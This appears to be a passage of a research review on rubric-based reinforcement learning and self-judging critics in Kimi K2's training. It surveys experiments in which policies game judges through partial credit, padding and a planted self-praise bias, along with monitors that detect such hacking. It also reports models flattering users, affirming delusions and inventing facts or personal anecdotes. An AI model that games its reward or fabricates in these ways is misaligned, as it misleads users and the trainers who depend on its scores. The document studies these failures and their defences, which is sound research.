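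Ye and colleagues, at the Chinese company Ant Group, ran the fullest published test of self-judging with rubrics around the time of K2's release. They used HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. Doctors wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with points for meeting criteria and deductions for some errors. They trained on the 4,000 easier conversations and tested on the other 1,000, which make up HealthBench Hard.

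The policy was Qwen3-32B. It wrote four answers per conversation, and the current version of the same model then checked each answer against each criterion separately. With an average of 11 criteria, this meant about 44 yes/no decisions per conversation. The reward was the points earned divided by the maximum, with negative totals counted as zero. GRPO then updated the model, which both wrote and graded the next batch. This procedure did not train the model's grading directly.

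For comparison, Ye and colleagues trained a second policy with a frozen copy of the original Qwen3-32B as its judge. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which took no part in the training, graded the finished models.

| Model | Judge during training | Score on HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | No RL | 0.147 |
| Qwen3-32B | Frozen Qwen3-32B | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-32B | Itself, at a lower grading temperature | 0.486 |
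| Qwen3-32B | Itself, at a higher grading temperature | 0.500 |

Most of the gain came from training on the doctors' rubrics, since the score tripled even with the frozen judge. Letting the judge change with the policy added 0.040 to 0.054. Both judges began as the same model, so the experiment compares a self-judge that changes with one that stays fixed, and doesn't show how an unrelated model would have done as judge. It does suggest that a judge can change during training without spoiling the reward.

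Training didn't make the model a worse judge. On a separate part of the benchmark, which compares a model's marking with that of doctors, the original Qwen3-32B scored 0.670 on macro F1, an accuracy measure that weights the verdicts "met" and "not met" equally. A policy trained by the frozen judge scored 0.675. The judge's score didn't fall during self-graded training either. On two themes, including responding under uncertainty, the final model agreed with doctors more than doctors on average agreed with one another. The rubrics here specified where an answer should express doubt, so a model grading itself didn't have to work out when confidence was justified.

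K2 did well on the same marking test, scoring 0.693, behind GPT-4.1 at 0.709 and ahead of Qwen3-32B. This is one of the few outside measurements of K2 as a judge, but it covers yes/no decisions on a doctor's criteria, while K2's critic compares whole answers using much looser criteria.

Self-grading still inflated the scores. For the same answers by the untrained Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-32B gave itself 0.288, K2 gave it 0.250 and GPT-4.1 gave it 0.147. Little of this inflation looks like favouritism, because K2 didn't write the answers and scored them nearly as high. Ye and colleagues attribute it to marking errors, which tend to raise scores when the grader is weaker. Inflation matters when it raises one style of answer more than another, but it does no harm when it raises all four answers in a group equally, because GRPO subtracts the group's average.

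Answers from both the self-graded policy and the one with the frozen judge grew longer throughout, until they reached the training limit, so self-grading can't be the whole cause. The self-graded policy reached the limit sooner. It improved on 82.5% of test conversations, mainly by giving more complete answers and taking more account of the user's situation, but its communication quality fell because its answers were less concise and harder to read.

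Ye and colleagues also tried something like the critic updates that Moonshot describes. They rewarded the model for reproducing 1,000 of GPT-4.1's past grading decisions, alongside the usual training on medical answers. This helped the smaller Qwen3-8B, whose HealthBench Hard score rose from 0.354 to 0.380 with Qwen3-32B as grader. Qwen3-32B performed worse with the added objective, although training on the grading decisions alone had made it a better grader. Ye and colleagues suggest that the larger model could already judge well enough and that the extra objective interfered. K2 is far larger than either model, so this result gives a reason to doubt that updating its critic only helped, though Moonshot's signals came from checkable tasks and not from another model's judgments.

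The results depend as much on the doctors' data as on the model. When Ye and colleagues replaced the doctors' conversations and rubrics with synthetic ones, the policy still improved but did worse than with the frozen judge and the doctors' data. They tested only medicine, and they note that K2's rubrics are few and general.

### Self-judges against outside judges

A model that grades its own work needs much less computing power. Ye and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 to run a frozen judge. Their self-judging run used 32 in total and finished each training step 25% to 35% faster.

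The other argument for self-judging is that judging is easier than writing. A model that writes a good answer one time in four may still be able to pick it out of the four. The judge can then improve as the policy does. This happened in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, and they suggest that a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at following instructions for judging.

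In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a larger judge would help. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct using a frozen copy of its starting version as the judge, which scored answers against rubrics for each question. They then repeated the training with three larger judges. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct graded the trained models on two medical and two scientific tests.

| Test | Untrained policy | Judge: frozen copy of the policy | Judge: Qwen2.5-7B | Judge: Llama 3.1 8B | Judge: Qwen3-30B |
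|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 32.2 | 44.5 | 45.3 | 43.7 | 45.9 |
| RaR-Medicine | 27.7 | 35.5 | 36.6 | 34.5 | 36.3 |
| ResearchQA | 41.2 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 56.8 | 55.4 |
| RaR-Science | 36.2 | 43.3 | 43.1 | 43.6 | 43.5 |

Averaged over the four tests, the policy gained 10.3 points with a copy of itself as judge and 11.0 with Qwen3-30B, a judge about 20 times its size. The gain was larger with Qwen3-30B on all four tests, but never by more than 1.4 points, so using an outside judge helped very little on these tasks. The final grader is from the same model family as Qwen3-30B, which may have inflated even that small advantage. The rubrics told every judge what to look for, and no judge had to compare two stories.

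The Meta-Rewarding researchers also tried using a larger, separate reward model, Starling-RM-34B, as the judge. After one round, the policy trained with Starling had a length-corrected win rate of 24.6%, against 27.9% for the policy that judged itself. They suspect that Starling's bias towards long answers caused the lower win rate.

The experiment closest to K2's loop is in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), where a coding agent compares pairs of its own attempts at a task. Both attempts have passed the tests, and the agent decides which shows better debugging and editing. Every ten training steps, the researchers had Kimi K2.5 judge 200 of the same pairs. Agreement between the two judges, measured by macro F1, stayed mostly between 0.6 and 0.7 but fell somewhat in the later part of training, while the agent kept improving.

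The falling agreement could mean that the self-judge was drifting, or that K2.5 was slower to recognise good work as the attempts changed. Without human verdicts on the late pairs, there is no way to tell which. A drifting judge does limited harm to a coding agent, because even its worst choice is a program that passes the tests. Essays aren't screened by tests first, so the critic's choice is the policy's only training signal.

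## How do policies cheat a rubric reward, and what stops them?

A policy can also cheat a judge that shares none of its training. Any judge can credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet (judge error). Even when the judge marks every criterion correctly, the rubric can omit something that matters (a rubric gap).

Suppose the rubric for the earlier question about a basil plant with yellow leaves includes the criterion "tells the user to water less and explains why". An answer that only says to water less doesn't meet it. If the judge gives the mark anyway, the policy learns that it can skip the explanation. A more careful judge would prevent this. But if no criterion covers false statements, even a careful judge would give full marks to an answer that says to water less, explains that wet roots run short of air, and adds that yellow basil leaves are poisonous.

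None of the experiments on these failures involved K2's training, so applying them to K2 is inference.

### Marks that a stronger judge would refuse

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both failures. The team, at the data company Scale AI, trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own weighted checklist. They ran the training twice in each subject and changed only the judge, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one.

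Three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, also graded the answers against the same checklists, but their grades were not used in training. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of these reference judges on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. The reference judges make mistakes, but they matched experts' pass-or-fail labels about as well as human graders match one another.

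Every 25 training steps, the team identified the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three reference judges rejected.

| Subject | Training judge | Share of new credits that all three reference judges rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
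| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the policy's newly credited points were false. The real share is probably higher, because a credit counted as false only if all three reference judges rejected it. Larger policies did no better when the team repeated this run with versions of Qwen2.5 two and four times the size. The false share again began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

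The cheating was not visible in the training reward, which kept rising while the reference judges' scores levelled off. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, the policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 at step 450.

The team also had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each of 53,447 false credits, and sorted the descriptions into three mistakes:

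- Partial credit (36.0%): the criterion requires several things, and the judge accepts an answer that has only some of them.
- Reading between the lines (34.6%): the judge credits a claim or an explanation that the answer never states.
- Loose matching (29.4%): the judge accepts a related idea, or any mention of the topic, in place of the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Those proportions also barely changed during training, so the policy seems to have learned to trigger the same few mistakes more often.

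K2's critic would probably make similar mistakes with any detailed rubric that Moonshot's data team wrote, and the mistakes would be harder to trace because the critic gives pairwise verdicts.

Reference judges are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They had the policy write ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write those answers when it saw only the prompt. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to answer without the rubric the way it would with it.

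In all four runs, the measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the reference judges' scores and reached its best value within 100 steps of their peak. A developer could therefore use it to decide when to stop training. Moonshot could calculate it for K2 by putting the rubrics in the prompt, but the signal would probably be weaker, because a general instruction to be clear and relevant changes an answer much less than a list of medical facts does.

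### A higher score for a worse answer

To look for rubric gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three reference judges compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the untrained model's on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Their preference switched from the trained policy to the untrained model when the rubric was removed on 304 of the 432 prompts where neither comparison was a tie.

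Both results can be true because the judges used different criteria. With the rubric, they checked how many of the listed items each answer contained. Without it, they rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities, then gave an overall rating.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
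| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Training improved only completeness. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and made more factual claims, including more false ones.

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. The team sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

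Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each. Nine require the answer to mention a particular fact, and one forbids false statements. A short answer that mentions four of the facts and makes no mistakes scores 5 out of 10. A long answer that mentions eight but makes three false statements scores 8. The long answer gets the higher score even if the judge marks every criterion correctly.

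During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for including something and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for avoiding something. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these correlations don't prove that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline. The problem was milder on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight goes to avoiding things. Verdicts with and without the rubric agreed on 58.5% of its untied prompts, compared with 27.8% on the team's own test, although the policy's answers to HealthBench questions had also grown less.

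The judges without a rubric were told to score an answer that lists many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one, which favours the untrained model. No doctors or patients compared the answers, and the team trained only one policy in each setting. The size of the reversal is therefore uncertain, but the extra false claims are a real loss regardless of how much a reader values brevity.

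K2 is probably less prone to this kind of bloat, because its published rubrics reward short answers and forbid certain phrases. But none of the five rubrics requires an answer to be true. The critic's freedom to use its own judgement should help, since it can mark down false claims it detects.

### Planting a bias to see who finds it

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows all of a judge's biases or when the policy discovers one. Wang and colleagues therefore planted four biases themselves in their test environment, CHERRL, including the self-praise bonus described earlier.

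CHERRL uses two judges, both Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. One scores an answer against the rubric, and the other checks only whether the planted feature is present, which adds 0.5 to the policy's reward. The policy, Qwen3-4B, is trained on the total, while the researchers can see both parts. CHERRL tests each bias on two tasks, following instructions and answering HealthBench's medical questions. It counts hacking as starting at the step where the total reward had diverged from the rubric score and the planted feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

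| Feature that earned the bonus | Onset, instructions | Onset, medicine | Success when told to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 | 100% |
| Phrases of blessing | No hacking | Step 68 | 98.7% |
| A fixed layout | Step 301 | No hacking | 66% |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 | 95% |

To explain the differences in timing, Wang and colleagues looked at the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and divided the odds that a successful answer contained the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. For self-praise on the instruction task, the ratio was 0.53, so the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers. For the particular words, it was 1.09. Within each task, the lower the ratio, the later the hacking began.

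The researchers' explanation is that ordinary training also encourages any feature that tends to accompany good answers, which gives the policy more chances to discover the bonus. If a feature tends to accompany bad answers, the bonus must first outweigh their lower rubric scores. The pattern is only suggestive because there were just three cases of hacking per task, but it also held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

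Once the policy had found a bias, it usually exploited that bias quickly. The exception was the fixed layout, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time even when prompted to. The share of its answers with that layout took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

The policy learned self-praise more slowly than the other biases, but self-praise did the most damage. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered Qwen3-4B's score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, from 31.7 to 23.7, while training without a planted bias raised it to 33.3. On HealthBench, training with the bonus lowered the score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4.

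Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares pairs of answers, didn't reveal the damage on the instruction task. The policy with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, while the policy without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model comparing the answers rewarded some of the same features. K2's critic also compares pairs, so it could probably miss similar tricks. Moonshot's rule against self-justification covers self-praise, but K2 would still be exposed to any bias that Moonshot's rules don't name.

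Wang and colleagues also built an agent that uses training logs to try to find when the cheating began. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones to identify a possible shortcut, then measures how common that shortcut is at different training steps to narrow down when its use rose sharply.

The best version found hacking in all six runs and was off from the reference step by 20 steps on average. Its largest error was on the fixed layout, where it chose step 383 instead of 301. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, was off by an average of 33 to 70 steps, depending on the model it used. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, failed to detect hacking in three of the six runs.

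Each of these runs had a single planted bias with a large bonus, so real biases would probably be harder to find. All six runs contained hacking, so the results don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent would also have less information in K2's logs. If K2's rewards are win rates, their average never changes, and the agent would have to find the shortcut from the answers alone.

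### Dropping some of the criteria at every step

A policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can satisfy the criterion "well-organized" on every prompt, whatever the rest of the answer contains. The trick keeps working because the criterion always counts toward the reward. To make such tricks less reliable, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every training step.

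All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same shortened rubric, so their scores remain comparable. The selection of criteria changes at the next step. At least three criteria remain each time, and evaluation uses the full rubric.

Suppose two answers each beat their group's average by four points, one through a single four-point criterion and the other by earning one point on each of four criteria. If training drops each criterion with a probability of 50%, both leads will average two points. But the first lead is always either four points or zero, while the second is between one and three points seven times out of eight. The signal is noisier when the lead comes from a single criterion, so the policy should learn more slowly from a trick that satisfies only one. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

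The experiments used three sizes of Qwen3, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on HealthBench Hard and on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. Without dropout, the reference judge's medical score for the 8B model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The table gives the reference judge's average scores over steps 400 to 600, after hacking had begun.

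| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout hardly changed peak scores but slowed the decline afterwards. The 8B model's science score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower medical score than dropping none (27.7 against 28.2), probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer.

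Some rubrics state the same requirement twice in different words. If each copy has an independent 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, at least one copy remains and keeps rewarding the trick. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested a version that groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. It scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across the six combinations of model and subject.

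Nearly all of these figures come from single training runs, except that the team ran Qwen3-4B on medicine with half the criteria dropped twice. One run scored 26.2, the figure in the table, and the other scored 23.1, no better than training without dropout. The medical gains could be due to chance. The 8B model's gains of six to seven points in science are less likely to be, because they appeared at both dropout rates.

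Dropout needs no extra judge calls because the judge already grades all the criteria in one call. Adding it to the reward function takes one line of code.

K2 probably shares the weakness that dropout addresses, because its general rubrics are the same for every prompt and don't change. But K2 would probably gain less from dropout, since the rubrics in this experiment averaged nearly 30 criteria and Moonshot published only five. If training dropped the ban on opening praise half the time, answers that open with a compliment could win those comparisons. Moonshot could exempt the ban from dropout, an option that Yang and colleagues mention but didn't test. K2's critic might also keep applying a dropped rubric because of its own preferences.

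### Attacking the rubric before training begins

Random dropout does nothing about a requirement that the rubric never contained. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find such omissions before the policy does. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric written by a language model and repeats four steps:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should pass every criterion but fail the task, and describes the flaw.
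2. A judge grades the answer against the rubric. The attack continues only if the answer passes everything.
3. A second judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the flaw is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the flawed answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the change.

In one example, a user asks for the capital of France, and the answer names Paris but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the city, so the answer gets full marks until the repair adds the missing fact to the rubric. The repair loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

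Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better, and counted a rubric as right if it scored that answer higher. RubricArmor averaged 77.1% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. The rubrics grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one benchmark, so the improvement came mostly from better criteria rather than more criteria.

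Most of the gain depended on the attacker writing answers with deliberate flaws. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing answers, and was 72.8% when it wrote answers that passed the rubric but had no deliberate flaw.

The team then trained three small Qwen models with these rubrics on 2,000 prompts from real conversations. RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 33.6%, against 32.4% for the next best method. Without the correction, another method led by 40.0% to 39.6%, which suggests that some of its advantage came from longer answers. Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence that their method reduces reward hacking.

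RubricArmor makes several model calls per prompt in every round, but it runs only once, before training, and more than half of the prompts stop early. A greater weakness is that a single model acts as the attacker, the second judge, the repairer and the reviewer, so a flaw that it can't recognise survives every step. The rubric also stops changing once training starts, so the policy can find weaknesses that the attacker missed.

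An attack loop would probably improve the rubrics that Moonshot's data team wrote for particular kinds of prompt, because their requirements can be concrete. The general rubrics would probably fail the first attack, since a short, relevant and neutral answer can satisfy all five and still be false. The loop would help less with stories, where the second judge would have to count a dull ending as a serious failure.

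### Making the critic prove its complaint

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed rubric with a critic that names one thing that is probably wrong with each answer, such as a date in a biography or an input that would make a program fail. An outside validator then checks the complaint. If the fault is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. Both models train on the results, so the critic has to keep finding new faults as the policy learns to avoid the old ones.

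An answer meets every requirement exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail. If a critic can reliably find that requirement, the validator doesn't need to check the others.

Wu and colleagues tested this on short biographies, checking facts against Wikipedia. The main measure, FactScore, is the proportion of an answer's factual claims that are correct. The results below are for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B.

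| Training method | FactScore | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.653 | None |
| Reward model | 0.723 | None |
| Validator checks every fact | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Critic picks one fact to check | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The critic produced slightly more accurate biographies with less than a fifth of the checks, but developers have to train a second model.

Two further experiments on the smaller Qwen3-4B tested which parts of the design mattered. One replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, and the other froze the critic.

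| Version | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Critic that keeps training | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

Training with random verdicts was useless. Training with the frozen critic produced the highest FactScore, partly because the policy learned to say less. Its biographies contained about 22 facts, down from about 32 before training, and the number of correct facts also fell. When the critic kept training, the policy made fewer errors and stated more correct facts. A reader who cares only about avoiding errors might still choose the biographies from the policy trained with the frozen critic.

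In programming, the critic proposed test cases. A frozen critic's success rate at exposing real bugs fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the policy adapted to it, while the critic that kept training stayed above 39%. The programs improved only slightly as a result. Averaged over several coding benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct scored 55.1 before training, 55.9 with ordinary test-based training and 56.6 with RLAC. RLAC used 192,000 test runs, compared with about 7.9 million for test-based training.

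These results support Moonshot's decision to keep updating K2's critic, at least where something outside the model can check the critic's verdicts. K2 would probably benefit from a validator for the factual claims in its advice and reports. But no validator can determine which of two stories is better, and the experiment with random verdicts shows that training a critic on uninformative labels doesn't help.

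### Paying for a stronger judge

A stronger judge is the most direct remedy for judge error. In the Scale AI experiments, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B cut false credits to about a seventh. Overall quality, rated without a rubric on the seven-point scale, also declined less. It fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. But the untrained model's answers were still preferred in comparisons without a rubric. Even in the closest case, science with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of them.

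A larger judge isn't always better. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the reference judges on more than 90% of criteria, almost matching the model six times its size. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 61.9% of criteria in medicine and 67.5% in science, and nearly all its errors gave answers credit they hadn't earned. Testing a judge on a few hundred answers before training would expose such a problem.

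Price limits how often developers can use the best judges. At the prices Yang and colleagues list in their dropout paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini per input token and 25 times as much per output token. They could afford Sonnet for checks every 20 steps, but not for grading 16 answers to every prompt throughout training.

K2 probably has much of this protection already, because its critic is as capable as the policy it judges. In Ant Group's experiment, K2 also marked medical answers almost as accurately as GPT-4.1. Judge error is therefore likely to be a smaller problem for K2 than for a policy graded by GPT-4o-mini, but the comparison with the untrained model suggests that gaps in the rubrics would remain. Mahmoud and colleagues propose adding criteria that penalise errors and padding, or giving such criteria more weight, though they haven't tested either change.

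## What does the released model's behaviour show?

In July 2025, Moonshot released K2-Base, which had only gone through pre-training, and K2-Instruct, which had also gone through SFT and RL. It released no version between these two and published no run without the self-critique reward, so K2-Instruct's behaviour reflects all of its training combined. We can still ask whether the model behaves as its critic's rubrics would lead us to expect, and whether another part of its training would explain the same behaviour.

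### Moonshot's own open-ended tests

The Kimi Team reported three results on open-ended prompts. The first comes from Arena-Hard v2.0, an English test with a language model as judge. The technical report, *Kimi K2*, doesn't name the judge. These are the win rates for K2-Instruct and six other models, all without extended reasoning:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| K2-Instruct | 85.0% | 54.5% |
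| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.8% | 48.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 68.5% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.5% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 59.8% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 59.3% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.6% | 51.6% |

The Kimi Team call both of K2's scores state of the art, but in their table Claude Opus 4 beats K2 on hard prompts by more than five points. K2 does have a large lead in creative writing, where it won about 5.7 comparisons for each loss, while Gemini won about 2.7 for each loss. If both faced the same opponent and the judge was consistent, K2 would beat Gemini in roughly 68% of direct comparisons.

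K2 also did 30.5 points better on creative writing than on hard prompts, the widest gap in the table. A reward that trains a model on creative writing could produce that gap, but part of it probably comes from an opponent that is weak in that category, since every model in the table did better on creative writing and Gemini's gap is 24.1 points.

A bigger problem is that Arena-Hard's judge may favour the same features as K2's critic. The critic's preference data included open-source datasets, which other developers can also use to train their judges. If both models scored dense imagery highly, for example, RL would make the imagery in K2's stories denser and raise its Arena-Hard score, whether or not readers enjoyed the result. Arena-Hard scores can be misleading, as they were for the self-praising policy in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

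The second result comes from a Chinese test that Moonshot built from real user queries. K2 won 65.4% of comparisons with ChatGPT-4o-latest, 64.6% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 59.6% with DeepSeek-V3-0324. It lost about 17% in each case, and the rest were ties. Moonshot restricts access to the queries so that no model can train on them, which rules out memorised answers. But the judge may have shared the critic's preferences, and the Kimi Team don't say whether people or a model picked the winners, or how many queries the test contains.

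People did judge the third test, the LMSYS Arena, where users submit their own prompts and vote without knowing which models wrote the answers. On 17 July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models, with more than 3,000 votes. This is the best evidence that people, and not just other models, rate K2's answers highly. But the ranking covers every kind of prompt, so a vote for a working program counts as much as a vote for a poem. Voters may also reward impressive details that they don't have time to check.

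### Flattery and delusions

Flattering users and agreeing with their false beliefs are separate habits, and K2's printed rubrics deal mainly with flattery. They penalise compliments, but none of them requires K2 to contradict a user who is wrong. One discourages remarks on how odd a query is. Most independent tests, however, measure flattery and agreement together.

Spiral-Bench, a test by the researcher Sam Paech, consists of 30 simulated conversations of 20 turns each, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*. K2 plays the user, a trusting character who may chase conspiracy theories or become manic, and nobody tells the tested model that the user is simulated. GPT-5 scores every round. The tested model gains credit for contradicting harmful statements, calming the conversation or recommending professional help, and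 loses credit for flattery, affirming delusions or giving dangerous advice.

The final safety score runs from 0 to 100, with GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 above 86 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 at 22.4. In September 2025 a user review on the forum LessWrong, *Kimi K2 personal review part 1*, put K2 fifth overall on the leaderboard. K2 also had the lowest sycophancy score, with only o3 close to it. Sycophancy was the measure on which K2 did best, and it is closer to what the rubrics forbid than the overall score is.

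K2's result is harder to interpret because K2 also plays the user in the test. Paech writes in *Spiral-Bench*, the project's documentation, that this is the default whichever model is being tested. Unless he changed that setting, K2 was replying to itself, and we don't know whether that made the test easier. The setup does show that K2 can write a gullible character on request, so its resistance to flattery is part of how it behaves as an assistant.

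Tim Hua (2025) ran a similar test in *AI induced psychosis*. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote nine characters whose mental state worsens over 12 messages, including a data analyst who finds patterns in prime numbers and ends up selling her house to fund her research. Grok-4, a model from xAI, played each character in conversation with eleven models, then graded their replies on how firmly they pushed back, whether they confirmed the delusion, whether they suggested professional help, and how well they followed criteria from a manual for treating psychosis.

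K2 rejected the delusions more strongly than any other model tested. "What you need right now is not validation, but immediate clinical help," it told one character. DeepSeek-V3 did worst, encouraging a character who planned to jump off a peak to find out whether he could fly. Hua describes K2's manner as that of a "science person" and says its bluntness isn't a good way to talk to someone with psychosis. The manual advises therapists to ask about the distress a delusion causes rather than attack the delusion.

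The same bluntness could come from rubrics that reward decisive answers and penalise hedging. If so, the pressure that makes K2 overstate its certainty elsewhere would have helped it here. Judging by K2's replies to these characters, the rubrics' criterion of empathy where appropriate had less effect.

Claude Sonnet 4 did very well in Hua's test and badly on Spiral-Bench, where it scored below GPT-4o. Hua suspects this is because his characters are visibly distressed, for example by a recent divorce or a lost job. Replacing Grok-4 with K2 as the simulated user didn't seem to make a difference. K2 did well with both sets of characters, which is more convincing than a good score on either test alone.

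Both tests rely on simulated users and model graders, and Hua spent only about ten days on his. They also reach models through programming interfaces, which may not match what people see in an app. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 and found large differences between the programming interface and the ordinary chat window. Behaviour through one programming interface also reversed within two months. K2 can be retested on exactly the same model, because anyone with the hardware can download the July 2025 version.

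### Vivid prose and invented facts

At the end of July 2025, K2 briefly led EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, until an anonymous model called Horizon Alpha overtook it. K2 kept first place on the creative-writing leaderboard. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* credits Moonshot's rubrics for this success. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his review *Kimi K2*, called the model "plausibly the best model for creative writing, outright".

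Other readers tried to identify what was different about K2's writing. John Pressman, quoted in a discussion of Mowshowitz's *Kimi K2* on LessWrong, noticed that it is full of specific names and places, which language models usually avoid. Another user agreed and enjoyed the effect, but complained that K2 constantly makes things up. These are enthusiasts' impressions, not measurements.

The two observations may have one cause. Suppose a user asks for a paragraph on the history of a small-town library. One answer says that it opened early in the last century with local support. Another says that a retired ship's carpenter opened it in 1911 with 340 donated books. A critic with no source to consult can't tell whether the carpenter existed, so it may prefer the second answer because it reads better. That preference is harmless in a short story, but in a history it rewards making up facts, which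 no printed rubric forbids.

Hua also found that K2 very often used phrases that implied it was a real person who had dealt with other people, including senior software testers. Under the conversational fluency rubric, K2 should handle "personal-analogy queries gracefully", which a critic could interpret as approval for such anecdotes. K2 could also have picked up the habit from human writing in its pre-training data.

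Moonshot tested K2's factual knowledge on SimpleQA, a set of short questions that models answer without documents. K2 answered 31.0% correctly, behind GPT-4.1 (42.3%) but ahead of DeepSeek-V3-0324 (27.7%), Gemini 2.5 Flash (23.3%), Claude Opus 4 (22.8%), Claude Sonnet 4 (15.9%) and Qwen3 (13.2%). This doesn't show whether K2 is overconfident, because the Kimi Team report only the share of correct answers. A model that answers 31 of 100 questions correctly, gets 19 wrong and declines 50 would score the same as one that also answers 31 correctly but makes up answers to the other 69.

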